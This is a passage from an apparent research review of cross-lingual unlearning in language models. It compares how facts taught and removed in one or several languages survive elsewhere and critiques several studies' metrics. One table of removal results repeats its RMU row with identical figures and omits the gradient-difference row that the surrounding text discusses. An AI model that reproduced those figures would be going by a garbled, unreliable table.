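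The unlearned models probably still held the facts, since they revealed them in 73 to 84 per cent of English tests designed to draw them out. Those tests used a looser measure that sometimes counted wrong answers as leaks. The 2.95 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence that English unlearning erased the facts in other languages, and the zeros in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are even weaker evidence.

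## Facts taught in a single language

A fact taught in one language can survive unlearning only in languages where the model could already recall it. It therefore helps to know which languages those are before trying to remove the fact.

### How far a fact spreads

Skow and colleagues measured this on the largest scale. They used three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Tiny Aya, which was designed to perform well in many low-resource languages. They taught the TOFU authors to 27 copies of each model, using a different language for each copy. For every copy, they compared the probability of the correct answers before and after teaching, in the teaching language and in the 173 other language-script pairs. The table gives the average rise.

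| Model | Question and answer in the teaching language | Question in another language, answer in the teaching language | Question and answer in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya | +0.85 | +0.49 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.84 | +0.47 | +0.10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.76 | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| Mean | +0.82 | +0.47 | +0.09 |

The models lost a little under half of the gain when the language of the question changed, and nearly all of it when the language of the answer changed too.

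Some of the loss occurs because a model barely knows the language. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, Llama-3.2-3B scored 84 per cent in English, 37 in Italian and 25 in Somali, which is no better than guessing. It can hardly state a newly learned fact in Somali. Tiny Aya scored lower than Qwen3-4B in most major languages but much higher in Hausa, Swahili and Malagasy. This may be why facts spread furthest in Tiny Aya, since 101 of the 174 language-script pairs count as low-resource. Access also varied widely between languages. About 65 per cent of the other languages passed Skow and colleagues' threshold for usable access in Tiny Aya and Qwen3-4B, against 30 per cent in Llama.

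Facts taught in Spanish spread furthest in all three models, with an average rise of 0.17 in other languages for Tiny Aya. English ranked sixth, ninth and tenth as a teaching language. However, questions in English gained more than questions in any other language in every model when the answer stayed in the teaching language.

These gains probably somewhat overstate what the models learned about the authors. Skow and colleagues subtracted the untaught model's probability, so the rise includes whatever the model picked up about the style of TOFU's answers. When the question is in another language but the answer is in the teaching language, the correct answer that the evaluator feeds in can also prompt the model. Suppose a model learned in Spanish and the question is in Swahili. After a few tokens, the model has received the Spanish for "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's father is", and it can finish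 the memorized sentence without having understood the question.

Xiang and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model write its own answer. They taught the TOFU authors to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B, in one of their five languages at a time, and scored the replies with a multilingual entailment model. For a reply $x$ and a reference $y$, the entailment model estimates the probability that one text implies the other ($P_E$), that they contradict each other ($P_C$) and that neither is the case ($P_N$). The score is

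$$S = \frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\big(1-P_C(x,y)\big)\big(1-P_N(x,y)\big).$$

This formula penalises partial matches heavily. If the model puts 0.6 on implication in both directions, 0.1 on contradiction and 0.3 on neither, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.38. Human raters agreed with the entailment model on 89 per cent of the answers they checked. In the three languages where the researchers also tested word overlap, it agreed with the raters on only 62 to 68 per cent.

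Multiplied by 100, the scores for Qwen2.5-7B before any removal were as follows.

| Taught in | Asked in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| German | 16 | 12 | 90 | 16 | 7 |
| Russian | 12 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

Every model scored between 82 and 99 in the language it was taught in and between 4 and 16 in the others. Much of the score in the other languages may come from guessing. Whichever other language they had learned from, the models scored between 10 and 14 on Chinese questions and between 11 and 16 on Russian ones, as one would expect if the points came from questions with guessable answers. Xiang and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the taught one and not with a retain-only model, so the guesses can't be subtracted exactly.

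But the models could retrieve more of the facts when told to answer the foreign-language questions in their teaching language. The English-taught model's score rose by 61 points on German questions, 30 on Russian, 29 on Chinese and 27 on Turkish. Adding the German gain to the score in the table gives about 72, compared with 93 on English questions. Models taught in other languages gained less, from 5 points for a German-taught model asked in Russian to 33 for German-taught and Turkish-taught models asked in English.

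So a German question often led the model to the English-taught fact, but the model couldn't put the fact into German. This agrees with the mixed account of storage, in which languages share the steps that identify the subject and the relation but not the step that produces the answer. A low score in German is therefore weak evidence that the model can't reach the fact from German, whether before or after unlearning.

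### Removal in the teaching language

A developer who knows which language a model learned a fact in can unlearn it in that language. Skow and colleagues tested this on each of their 81 models with three methods: RMU, which scrambles hidden states; gradient difference, with a weight of 1 on forgetting and 5 on retaining; and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that no longer compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. They stopped each method once it had removed about 95 per cent of the added access in the teaching language. The first three columns of figures below give the percentage by which unlearning closed the gap between the taught model and the retain-only model.

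| Method | Question and answer in the teaching language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Other languages with at least 90% removed | Access left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 30.0% | 49.2% |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 18.0% | 75.4% |

Removal above 100 per cent means that residual access has fallen below zero. The unlearning objective keeps penalising the right answer after the knowledge is gone, and even a small overshoot gives a large percentage in languages where teaching had added little.

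Gradient difference therefore looks better in this table than it is. It removed at least 90 per cent of the gained access in 71.1 per cent of languages, but that share includes every language where it overshot, and a model that had started replying in the wrong language or in gibberish would also score as having forgotten. The SimNPO and RMU figures are easier to interpret. Outside the teaching language, their averages stay below 100 per cent, and the model kept more than a tenth of the access it had gained in between 70 and 82 per cent of the other languages.

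All three methods closed over 90 per cent of the gap on foreign-language questions with answers in the teaching language. I don't think this shows that the removal reached the fact through other languages.

When only the question is in another language, the answer still consists of the words that the method trained the model to avoid. Gradient difference and SimNPO lower the probability of a Spanish answer, for example, and RMU scrambles the hidden states on Spanish text about the author, including the answer that the evaluator feeds in. Both effects would appear whatever the language of the question. When the answer is in another language too, the removal examples contained none of the scored sentences, and RMU's figure falls to 63.5 per cent. RMU worked on the eighth layer, out of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and 36 in Qwen3-4B. Networks may still process each language partly in its own way at that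 depth, which would help explain why RMU carried over least.

The worst-language figures need some care, because the worst of several dozen languages will look bad partly by chance. For each method, Skow and colleagues recorded which language kept the most access to the facts in each of 70 unlearned models. After gradient difference, no language was worst more than four times, and in 12 models no language stayed above the retain-only level, so much of that method's 26.2 per cent could be noise. After RMU, Russian was worst in 27 of the 70 models and English in 10, which is too regular for chance. In the ten models where English was worst, the model had learned and unlearned the facts in another language but kept much of its access in English.

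Xiang and colleagues' results add little on this point. In their English-taught model, scores in the other languages started at 10 to 15 and fell by 4 to 9 points after unlearning in English. Without a retain-only model for comparison, the remaining scores could reflect surviving knowledge or guesswork.

### Removal in another language

The experiment is much more informative in the opposite direction, where facts are removed in a language other than the teaching language and the model is then questioned in the teaching language. In that case the model starts from a score of 82 to 99, far above what guessing could produce. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-7B lost in its teaching language, with negative numbers indicating a rise.

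| Taught in (score before removal) | Removed in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (93) | 90 | 7 | 17 | 13 | 16 |
| Chinese (82) | 0 | 77 | −2 | −2 | −6 |
| German (90) | 41 | 3 | 86 | 10 | 8 |
| Russian (95) | 10 | 6 | 11 | 90 | 3 |
| Turkish (99) | 55 | 17 | 29 | 16 | 95 |

Removal in English lowered the English-taught model's score by 90 of its 93 points, but removal in any other language lowered it by only 7 to 17. The researchers repeated each removal with five pairs of authors, and the results varied widely between pairs. The 7-point loss after removal in Chinese has a margin of error of 9 points, so there may have been no loss.

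The German case shows most clearly that the facts were still there. When told to reply in English, the model correctly answered many German questions about the English-taught facts, so German questions could reach those facts. Unlearning then trained the model on the same German questions, yet the English score fell by only 17 points. If unlearning had erased whatever record those questions reached, the English answers should have disappeared too. It must have changed something narrower, such as how the model responds to German questions or how it produces German answers.

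English removal had a much larger effect on the Turkish-taught model. Training this model to give up its English answers lowered its score on Turkish questions from 99 to 44, even though it had scored only 11 on English questions beforehand.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that English questions activate the same internal concepts as Turkish ones, so unlearning in English interferes with the concepts Turkish answers rely on. Across the 20 pairs of different languages, they found a correlation of 0.50 between the gain from answering in the teaching language and the points lost after unlearning. Pairs with a strong link between question and fact tend to pass on more forgetting, but the link accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The explanation also fits poorly with their own analysis of the network's layers, which found the shared representations largely intact after unlearning.

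A learned refusal could explain part of this result, but not all of it, because gradient ascent and NPO, which don't use refusals, showed qualitatively similar patterns. DPO, the main removal method in these experiments, rewards refusals. If the model learned to refuse questions about a certain author, it could also refuse Turkish questions about the same person, whose name looks the same in both languages. Scores on the retained authors changed very little, so any such refusal would have to be specific to the forgotten authors.

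Removal also spread very unevenly across languages. The Chinese-taught model lost nothing when facts were removed in any other language, and removal in English lowered the Russian-taught model's score by only 10 points. Script and language family account for some of this variation.

### False news in one language

The earliest of these experiments, *Learn and Unlearn* (Lu and Koehn, 2024), used news stories instead of biographies. It planted false claims in Llama 3 8B in one language at a time, to simulate a developer's filters catching harmful text in English but missing it in other languages.

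The researchers started from 100 real news abstracts and added an invented detail to each. One false version claims that an exhibition about AI and art at the Museum of Modern Art in New York contains subliminal messages. GPT-4o expanded every true story into 100 articles and every false version into 20, for 10,000 true articles and 2,000 false ones. The true articles stayed in English. The researchers used a translation model to translate the false ones into German, French, Chinese, Russian, Javanese, Urdu, Hausa and Armenian, then trained nine models, one on the false articles in each of these languages and one on the false articles in English. A tenth model trained only on the true articles and produced almost none of the false claims, so guessing explains very little of the results.

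Lu and Koehn asked 100 questions about the false details in each of the nine languages, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply contained the claim. Models repeated the claim in at least 60 of 100 replies when the question was in the language it was planted in. When the two languages were different but both high-resource, the count often passed 40. Lu and Koehn also state that claims planted in any of the languages were repeated at least 20 times when the question was in English. This conflicts with their reported results for the Hausa model, which repeated the claims 82 times in Hausa and at most 11 times in any other language.

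Counts above 40 are far higher than the 4 to 16 points in Xiang and colleagues' table, and differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Lu and Koehn let the model reply in any language and counted the claim wherever it appeared. On questions about the false details in high-resource languages, 62 per cent of replies contained English and 30 per cent contained the planted language, and some mixed the two. Their models were also trained on 20 long articles about each claim and on true English articles about the same event, which gave them related facts to link the false detail to.

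For the removal, the researchers wrote new articles about the same stories in different wording and used gradient difference, with the true articles as the retain set. They stopped if the model's answers about the true stories got more than 20 per cent worse. When the planted language was English, removal in English cut the false replies by 94 per cent across all question languages. The table shows the change in the number of false replies when the planted language was not English.

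| Language of the removal text | Question in English | Question in the planted language | Question in another high-resource language | Question in another low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | −90% | −55%, then no further fall | −63% | smaller falls, some rises |
| Planted language only | +11% | −97% | little change | −84% |
| 20 unrelated languages | +30% | not reported separately | +25% | +117% |
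| Half English, half planted | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone | nearly all gone |

Unlearning in only English or only the language in which the facts were planted worked well in that language but left the facts accessible in the other. Of these three approaches, only unlearning in a mixture of both languages worked in every language tested. Lu and Koehn found that larger mixtures also worked, as long as they included both English and the planted language.

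Hwang and colleagues take this result to show that knowledge gained through cross-lingual spread persists after English-only unlearning. That holds for low-resource languages, but the claims that had spread to English mostly disappeared. Much of what survived was in the language in which the claims were planted, where the model had learned them directly.

Lu and Koehn base their explanation on the languages in which models replied. Replies to questions in low-resource languages often included the planted language, which suggested to them that models answer these questions using knowledge still tied to the original text, but use knowledge that has moved into a more general form for questions in high-resource languages. This would explain why removal in English helped with high-resource questions and removal in the planted language helped with low-resource ones.

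Some of the fall in false claims in low-resource languages may instead come from general damage to the model. The researchers repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version and tested it on translated maths and science questions. After removal only in the language in which the claims were planted, accuracy fell from 0.77 to 0.30 in Chinese, from 0.64 to 0.26 in Urdu and from 0.30 to 0.07 in Hausa. A model this damaged would repeat fewer false claims in Urdu or Hausa whether or not it had forgotten them. Mixed removal lowered accuracy by at most 0.02 in any language, so general damage can't explain its success.

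After unlearning in 20 unrelated languages, false replies fell in the three of those languages that Lu and Koehn checked but rose in languages outside the set, which is also hard to reconcile with erasure. They conclude that unlearning had pushed the claims behind language barriers without removing them. A rise of 117 per cent may represent few replies if the starting count was low. Still, this training only pushed the model away from the claims, so it is unlikely to have taught them. It is more likely that the model already held claims it had not been stating, and that the number of false replies measures how readily it states a claim rather than how much it has stored.

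To use the mixed method, a developer has to find out which language the model learned the claim in. Lu and Koehn suggest measuring perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. The model with claims planted in Armenian had a perplexity of 1.09 on the Armenian false articles, compared with 3.43 for the original instruction-tuned model, and perplexity changed far less in most other languages. The check works only for someone who already has the false text and can translate it into every candidate language.

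### What a single teaching language rules out

In all three studies, the model learned the fact from text in only one language, so an answer that survives unlearning can't come from a second copy learned from text in another language.

TOFU is a possible exception because it has been public since January 2024, so newer models may have seen the English version in pretraining. Xiang and colleagues tested their models for this before teaching them the facts. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B had word overlaps of 0.44 and 0.37 with the correct answers, about the same as the 0.44 and 0.36 that Maini and colleagues found for two models released before the dataset. Two of Skow and colleagues' models are more recent, but their retain-only models started from the same pretrained weights, so anything left over from pretraining would raise both sides of the comparison and cancel out in residual access.

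The removal examples also state the fact, often in a language the model had not learned it in, but they can't be the source of the surviving answers either, because the model could already give those answers before the removal began.

These results don't fit strictly separate storage for each language. If English text left a record that only English questions could use, the English-taught model should not have gained 61 points on German questions when only the language of its reply changed. The results also don't fit complete erasure of a single shared record, because RMU left on average more than a third of the added access in other languages, and German removal left most of the English answers in place.

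That leaves three explanations. Unlearning may suppress the answer only in certain languages, it may damage the part of recall that produces answers in one language, or a single set of articles may leave more than one usable record in the weights. Lu and Koehn's results are compatible with all three. Removal in English blocked recall of the claims in English but only partly in the planted language, and removal in the planted language did the reverse. We would expect this pattern from separate copies if the model had learned the claims in both languages, but it learned them from articles in one. So losing a fact only in the removal language doesn't prove that a model that learned it in ten languages held ten copies.

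## Facts taught in several languages at once

When researchers teach a model a fact in several languages at once, an answer that survives unlearning may come from a separate copy of the fact or from incomplete removal. A loss in a language that the removal did not use is therefore more informative. Joint teaching also makes such a loss easier to measure, because the model starts out recalling the fact well in every language used for teaching, whereas a model taught in one language gains little ability to recall it in the others.

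### Ten teaching languages, one removal language

Farashah and colleagues fine-tuned Aya-Expanse 8B on all 200 TOFU authors in English, French, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Farsi, Korean, Hindi, Hebrew and Indonesian. Afterwards, the model assigned probabilities of 0.90 to 0.98 in every language to the correct answers about the two authors chosen for removal. The retain-only model, which was fine-tuned without those two authors, assigned 0.08 to 0.13, except in Hindi, where it assigned 0.31.

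The researchers then trained the model to forget the two authors in one language at a time, using three methods: gradient difference, NPO and GradDiff-KL. GradDiff-KL is gradient difference with an extra penalty for drifting from the predictions the model made before it learned about any of the authors.

They conclude that unlearning mainly affects the language used for removal. But they also report that removal in Russian cut the probability of the English answers to 0.20 of its taught level, and removal in English cut the Russian answers to 0.38. These effects are large given that the model had also learned from text in the affected language.

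Both figures come from GradDiff-KL, the method whose effects spread furthest. The table converts the published probabilities for all three methods into residual access, where 1 means removal had no effect and 0 means the model matches the retain-only model.

| Method | Removal language | Average of the other nine languages | English after removal in Russian | Russian after removal in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
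| Gradient difference | −0.14 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GradDiff-KL | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The conclusion holds in the sense that every method reduced access most in the language used for removal. With NPO, the other languages kept nine-tenths of their access, close to what would be expected if each language had its own copy of the facts. With GradDiff-KL, they lost about three-fifths of it on average, so "language-specific" describes that result poorly. Individual pairs of languages varied even more. After GradDiff-KL removal in Indonesian, residual access in English and French was slightly below zero, while removal in French left 0.78 in Hindi.

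Farashah and colleagues call the cross-lingual effects largely independent of the method, because the results for different methods correlate at 0.77 to 0.92. These correlations show that the same pairs of languages tend to rank high or low under each method. They don't compare the overall size of the effects, so they would be just as high if one method removed ten times as much knowledge from the other languages as another method did.

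The three methods also reached different degrees of forgetting. NPO left about a fifth of the access in the removal language, while the other two pushed the answers below the retain-only level. Their extra updates may account for some of the loss elsewhere. NPO may be more selective, or the researchers may have stopped it earlier. Comparing the methods at the same degree of forgetting, as Skow and colleagues do, would help distinguish these explanations.

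The losses under GradDiff-KL are still hard to explain if the model stores a strictly separate copy of the facts for each language. After removal in Russian, the probability the model gave to the English answers fell from 0.98 to 0.19 for the two forgotten authors and to 0.85 for the retained authors. General damage or a pull back towards the untaught model would have lowered both by similar amounts, so most of the loss was specific to the forgotten authors, which an intact English copy should have prevented.

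A block triggered by the author's name could produce the same pattern without any shared record of his biography. That is plausible for Indonesian, which uses the same letters as English and often spells names the same way, but less so for Russian or Korean, because a translator would normally write the name in Cyrillic or Korean letters. GradDiff-KL removal in Korean left the English answers at 0.12, close to the 0.09 of the retain-only model. A block that worked across scripts would have to respond to the person and not to the spelling of his name. A model that recognises the same person in Korean and English already shares something between the two languages, though perhaps not the facts about him.

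Replies in the wrong language are another possible confound. In one example, the model that had unlearned in Indonesian by gradient difference answered an Indonesian question in English. But a tendency to switch to English would not lower the probability of English answers, so it can't explain why unlearning in Indonesian affected English so strongly.

### Which direction is stronger

The difference between 0.20 and 0.38 suggests that forgetting spreads more easily from Russian to English than from English to Russian. Farashah and colleagues treat this as one of several asymmetries and suggest that a model forms more robust representations of languages with more training text. The other two methods don't show this asymmetry. With gradient difference, answers in the other language had a probability of 0.45 whether the removal was in Russian or English. With NPO, residual access was 0.83 in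 both directions.

Their example of English and Indonesian has the same problem. After unlearning in English by gradient difference, the model still answered an Indonesian question about Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace with "Kuwait City, Kuwait". After unlearning in Indonesian, it wrongly answered the English question with "Paris, France". The researchers present this as evidence that unlearning in Indonesian affects English more than the reverse. Across all the questions, however, unlearning in English lowered the probability of the Indonesian answers from 0.95 to 0.28, while unlearning in Indonesian lowered the probability of the English answers from 0.98 to 0.34. If anything, unlearning in English had the larger effect on the other language. The model could also easily have guessed Kuwait City from the name Al-Kuwaiti.

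According to the paper's text, removal in Arabic had only a marginal effect on Farsi. But under GradDiff-KL, the method this comparison refers to, the probability of the Farsi answers fell from 0.91 to 0.41.

All these figures concern the same two authors, and Xiang and colleagues' results varied widely from one pair of authors to another. The size of the spread is therefore more reliable than its direction in any one pair of languages.

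### Twenty authors and seven methods

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck ran a harder test, removing 20 authors instead of two. They did this in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and in Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. The seven methods they tested on Llama, Mistral and Aya models included their own, UNLEARN, for which they have applied for a patent. It identifies directions in the weights associated with the forget set, separates them from directions that the retained material also uses, and removes only the forget-set directions, by projection instead of further training.

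Interpreting the results requires knowing which languages each model learned the authors in, which the paper does not state. It says that the older models, Llama 2 and Mistral, overfit to "information learned in unknown languages", which implies that they read Spanish text. In each evaluation language, the taught model's starting scores are also the same or nearly the same whatever the removal language, so the researchers don't seem to have taught a new model for each removal language. They may have taught one model in all the languages, which would be comparable with the design of Farashah and colleagues, or a separate model for each evaluation language.

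Forget quality in the paper probably has its usual meaning, a comparison with a model trained only on the retained data, as in TOFU, although the paper describes it as a comparison with the original model. The taught models score around $10^{-15}$ before any unlearning, whereas a model compared with itself would score 1.

The table gives the results for Llama 3 after removal in English. Utility combines several measures of what the model still knows about retained authors, real authors and the world. The researchers count a forget quality above 0.1 as success.

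| Method | English utility | English forget quality | Spanish utility | Spanish forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (taught model) | 0.62 | below $10^{-14}$ | 0.59 | below $10^{-12}$ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | below $10^{-20}$ | 0.00 | below $10^{-20}$ |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | below $10^{-20}$ | 0.05 | below $10^{-20}$ |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 | 0.09 | below $10^{-13}$ |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.42 | below $10^{-11}$ |
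| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 | 0.51 | 0.197 |

Lizzo and Heck conclude that most methods fail to remove facts outside the removal language, but their Spanish results support a weaker claim. A forget quality near zero can mean that the model still knows the facts or that it has stopped working. After gradient difference, Spanish utility was 0.05, so the model had lost nearly all its ability in Spanish, and its low forget quality doesn't show that the Spanish facts survived. FLAT, which adjusts the training loss using only the forget data, is the easiest failure to interpret because it left about 70 per cent of Spanish utility. Its low forget quality is more likely to reflect surviving knowledge, though some of it could still be due to damage.

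Removing facts in English with gradient difference harmed the model's Spanish much more than its English. Removing them in Spanish left utility at 0.56 in Spanish and 0.11 in English. A likely reason is that the retain examples were in the removal language, so they protected the model's abilities only in that language.

This conflicts with the experiment on Aya-Expanse, where gradient difference in English lowered French utility only from 0.51 to 0.48. Under the same method, the Aya model that Lizzo and Heck used, Aya-23, fell from 0.52 to 0.06 in Spanish. They removed ten times as many authors, which probably meant many more updates. Results from a small removal may therefore be a poor guide to the effects of a larger one.

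UNLEARN spread forgetting from English to other languages without destroying the model's ability to use them. After removal in English, Llama 3's forget quality was 0.249 in Italian and 0.174 in Hindi written in Latin letters, but 0.040 in Hindi in its own script, where utility also fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Removal in Hindi had little effect in the other languages, with a forget quality of 0.002 in English and 0.00004 in Spanish. The loss of the Spanish facts after English removal would be evidence against a separate Spanish copy if Llama 3 had been trained on Spanish text about the authors. It would be much weaker evidence if the training text was only in English, because the model would have had no Spanish copy to lose.

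The researchers also removed the facts in every language except one and tested the model in that language. In Llama 4, forget quality in English was 0.310 after removal in all the other languages together, compared with 0.254 after removal in the best single other language and 0.369 after removal in English itself. In Hindi the three figures were 0.123, 0.085 and 0.188.

Lizzo and Heck report that joint removal beat single-language removal for every language left out of the removal, but their results include exceptions. In Aya-23, forget quality in Spanish was 0.165 after joint removal and 0.248 after removal in English alone. In Magistral, a later model from the Mistral family, the corresponding scores for Italian were 0.210 and 0.211. Forget quality is a p-value, so a rise from 0.085 to 0.123 crosses the researchers' threshold without showing that the model forgot much more.

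### Removal in every teaching language

A developer who knows every language in which a model learned a fact can remove it in all of them. *μ²-Bench*, a benchmark by Hwang and colleagues, tests whether the model then also loses the fact in languages that were not used to teach it.

The researchers invented 250 people and gave each a name and 20 attributes, such as a favourite fruit or a biggest fear. They taught Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B about 200 of these people in four languages. One set of models learned in English, German, Indonesian and Afrikaans, and was also tested in Spanish, Latvian, Chinese and Urdu. The other set learned in Chinese, Greek, Macedonian and Thai, and was also tested in English, Latvian, Korean and Urdu. The researchers then used all four teaching languages to make the models unlearn 1, 3 or 5 per cent of the people, comparing gradient ascent, gradient difference,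 NPO and LingTea, a method designed for multilingual models.

LingTea ranked first in 72 of 84 comparisons in the untaught languages and in 58 of 84 in the teaching languages. The 84 comparisons come from seven measures applied to 12 combinations of model, language set and removal size. Four of the seven measures are versions of the same separability score, so there are fewer than 84 independent tests. The rankings also don't show how much each method removed. The next table gives the percentage of answers about the targeted people that an AI judge still marked correct after the researchers had removed six people, 3 per cent of the total.

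| Model and teaching languages | Teaching languages, LingTea | Teaching languages, other methods | Untaught languages before removal | Untaught languages, LingTea | Untaught languages, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English set | 92 | 100 | 80 | 71 | 78–79 |
| Gemma, Chinese set | 97 | 98 | 80 | 75 | 75–80 |
| Qwen, English set | 35 | 88–97 | 41 | 16 | 33–37 |
| Qwen, Chinese set | 5 | 34–43 | 27 | 5 | 13–17 |

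LingTea ranked first on Gemma, but all the methods largely failed there. The model still answered more than nine in ten questions correctly in the teaching languages. This is partly because the benchmark sets a 90 per cent floor on answer probability for the retained people, which limits how aggressive any method can be. The probability score also overstated the forgetting. LingTea halved the answer probability in Gemma's first set of languages, from 1.00 to 0.50, but the model can still give an answer after its probability has halved.

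Qwen forgot much more, so its results are more useful for the storage question. In the English set, LingTea left 35 per cent of the answers correct in the teaching languages. In the untaught languages, accuracy fell from 41 to 16 per cent, which left a similar share, 39 per cent, of the originally correct answers. Gradient difference removed much less, leaving 88 per cent in the teaching languages and 81 per cent in the untaught ones. The model's ability to answer in the untaught languages seems to have depended on what it had learned from the four teaching languages, and to have weakened along with it.

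The match was looser in the Chinese set, where LingTea left 5 per cent of the answers in the teaching languages and 17 per cent of the original correct answers in the untaught ones. These low figures are hard to interpret because the researchers drew the attributes from short lists, with four seasons, five tastes and seven instruments, and a model that knew only the lists would guess about 10 per cent of the answers correctly. Qwen's 5 per cent is below that level, so the model may have learned to avoid the right answer rather than forgotten it.

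In one of the benchmark's examples, the model completed an English answer with "wolves" before unlearning. After unlearning, its most probable next word was *lobos*, the Spanish for wolves. Spanish was not a teaching language in either set, so the word can't have come from a Spanish copy of the fact. The model must have combined what it learned about the person in other languages with its general knowledge of Spanish. Unlearning had made the English word less likely, but the model could still use the fact to choose the Spanish one.

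The researchers unlearned the facts in all four languages used to teach them, so the experiment can't test whether the model stored a separate copy for each of those languages. It does show that unlearning a fact in every language in which it was taught doesn't guarantee that the fact is gone, even in those languages.

### Jointly and singly taught models under the same removal

Researchers can test whether text in each language creates its own copy of a fact by comparing a model taught in several languages with one taught in a single language. Suppose one model learns about the authors only in English and another learns about them in English and Russian. The researchers then remove the authors in Russian from both models and ask about them in English. If the Russian text had created a separate copy, removal in Russian would mostly affect that copy, and the English answers should survive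 better in the model taught in both languages. If both texts had strengthened one shared record, the English answers should survive no better in that model, and perhaps worse, because it has a stronger link between Russian questions and the record.

Skow and colleagues come closest to this comparison. Besides their 81 models taught in one language, they taught 22 models in three to six languages. They ran their main removal experiments on nine of these, which were versions of Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, each taught in three different sets of six languages. They removed 20 TOFU authors with SimNPO, using one, two or three of the six languages and the same stopping rule as for the models taught in one language.

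| Languages that taught the facts | Qwen3-4B | Tiny Aya | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Chinese | 42 | 41 | 54 |
| English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali, Swahili | 49 | 40 | 49 |
| English, German, Indonesian, Swahili, Turkish, Vietnamese | 33 | 25 | 35 |

The figures are the percentages of access that remained in the three languages left out of the removal, averaged over all 20 ways of choosing three languages from six. The choice made a large difference. In the second set, the worst choice left about twice as much access as the best.

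The unlearned models' replies were consistent with these probabilities. For three arbitrary choices of removal languages in the first set, a judge found complete facts in 27 to 29 per cent of replies and at least part of a fact in 51 to 52 per cent. Those averages include the removal languages, so the rates in the other languages were probably higher. The pattern also held outside TOFU. When the researchers removed short stories and biographies from Qwen3-4B, 41 per cent of the access remained in the languages they had left out.

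Across the nine jointly taught models, an average of 41 per cent of access remained after removal in three languages. In the singly taught models, removal in the one teaching language left only 18 per cent in other languages. The fact therefore survived better where the model had read it directly, even though the researchers removed it in three times as many languages. The difference is in the direction expected if the models stored separate copies of the fact.

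The difference between 18 and 41 per cent is weak evidence for them. The singly taught models had gained little access in other languages, so the 18 per cent is an unstable average, and overshoot in some languages lowers it. The 18 per cent also covers a much wider range of languages, many of them low-resource, while the 41 per cent covers only languages in which the models had been taught directly.

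The mixed account predicts the same result. If languages share a record of the author but each has its own step for turning that record into an answer, then teaching in Spanish strengthens the Spanish step. Removal in English and Arabic would only partly damage the shared record, and the stronger Spanish step could still retrieve what was left. Neither explanation requires the Spanish text to have created a second copy of the fact.

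Skow and colleagues also removed facts from the six-language models in one language at a time. These runs would be a closer comparison with singly taught models than removal in three languages, except that the six-language models had learned each fact from six texts instead of one. A fact learned from six texts may be harder to remove wherever the model stores it.

A comparison of two other studies suggests the opposite. Xiang and colleagues taught a model facts in English, and it kept about 86 per cent of its score on English questions, on average, when they removed the facts in another language. Farashah and colleagues taught a model in ten languages, and it kept 87 per cent of its English access, on average, after NPO removal in another language. The English answers survived about equally well whether or not the model had texts in the removal language from which to form separate copies.

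That match could easily be a coincidence. The two studies used different models, different scores and different but related removal methods, and the ten-language model kept far less of its English access under the other two methods, 50 per cent with gradient difference and 27 per cent with GradDiff-KL. The English-taught model also gave the facts little probability in Russian or Chinese before removal, so training on the Russian and Chinese examples could reduce it only slightly, and the model's English answers may have survived because the removal was weak.

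The existing comparisons therefore don't settle whether models store separate copies of a fact for each language. A better test would use a pair of languages such as English and German, since Xiang and colleagues' English-taught model could already recall most of the facts when asked in German and answering in English. It would also need a third model trained on two different wordings of each English biography. That model would get as much training on the facts as the English-German one, so any difference between them would come from the second language rather than the extra text.

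## Facts the model learned in pretraining

When a developer has to remove real knowledge from a model, such as someone's address or the text of a novel, the model usually learned it in pretraining. The experiments on invented authors instead add facts after pretraining, when the model already knows the languages. Farashah and colleagues, for example, made only five passes over their question-answer pairs. Real facts usually appear in many more contexts, and partly while the links between the model's languages are still forming. A few passes over fixed questions might leave a record tied to those questions in one language, whereas repeated exposure in different contexts might produce one general record or several strong ones.

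Models trained from scratch on synthetic data can either share facts between languages or fail to. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) divided a set of sentence templates into two groups, treated each group as a separate language, and trained small models on facts written in them. One model eventually answered every test question correctly across the two languages, and another never did. In another result, a single model transferred years perfectly from one language to the other but not cities, which it recalled perfectly within a language. Perfect recall in each language therefore doesn't show that a model shares the fact between them, and a model may share one kind of fact and not another.

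Real pretraining facts are harder to study because researchers rarely know which languages the model learned them from, and because training a retain-only model would mean repeating pretraining. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, avoid both problems by choosing only subjects, such as Hurricane Helene, that are newer than their base model, Llama 3.1. They teach the model these facts by fine-tuning in ten languages, so they can also train a retain-only model. The facts are real, but the model learns them the same way it would learn about an invented author. For WMDP, a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, researchers skip the teaching step because, as *ICCU* (2026) points out, much of the material was already in the pretraining data. This makes the test more realistic but leaves it without a retain-only model.

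### Thirty-two sentences

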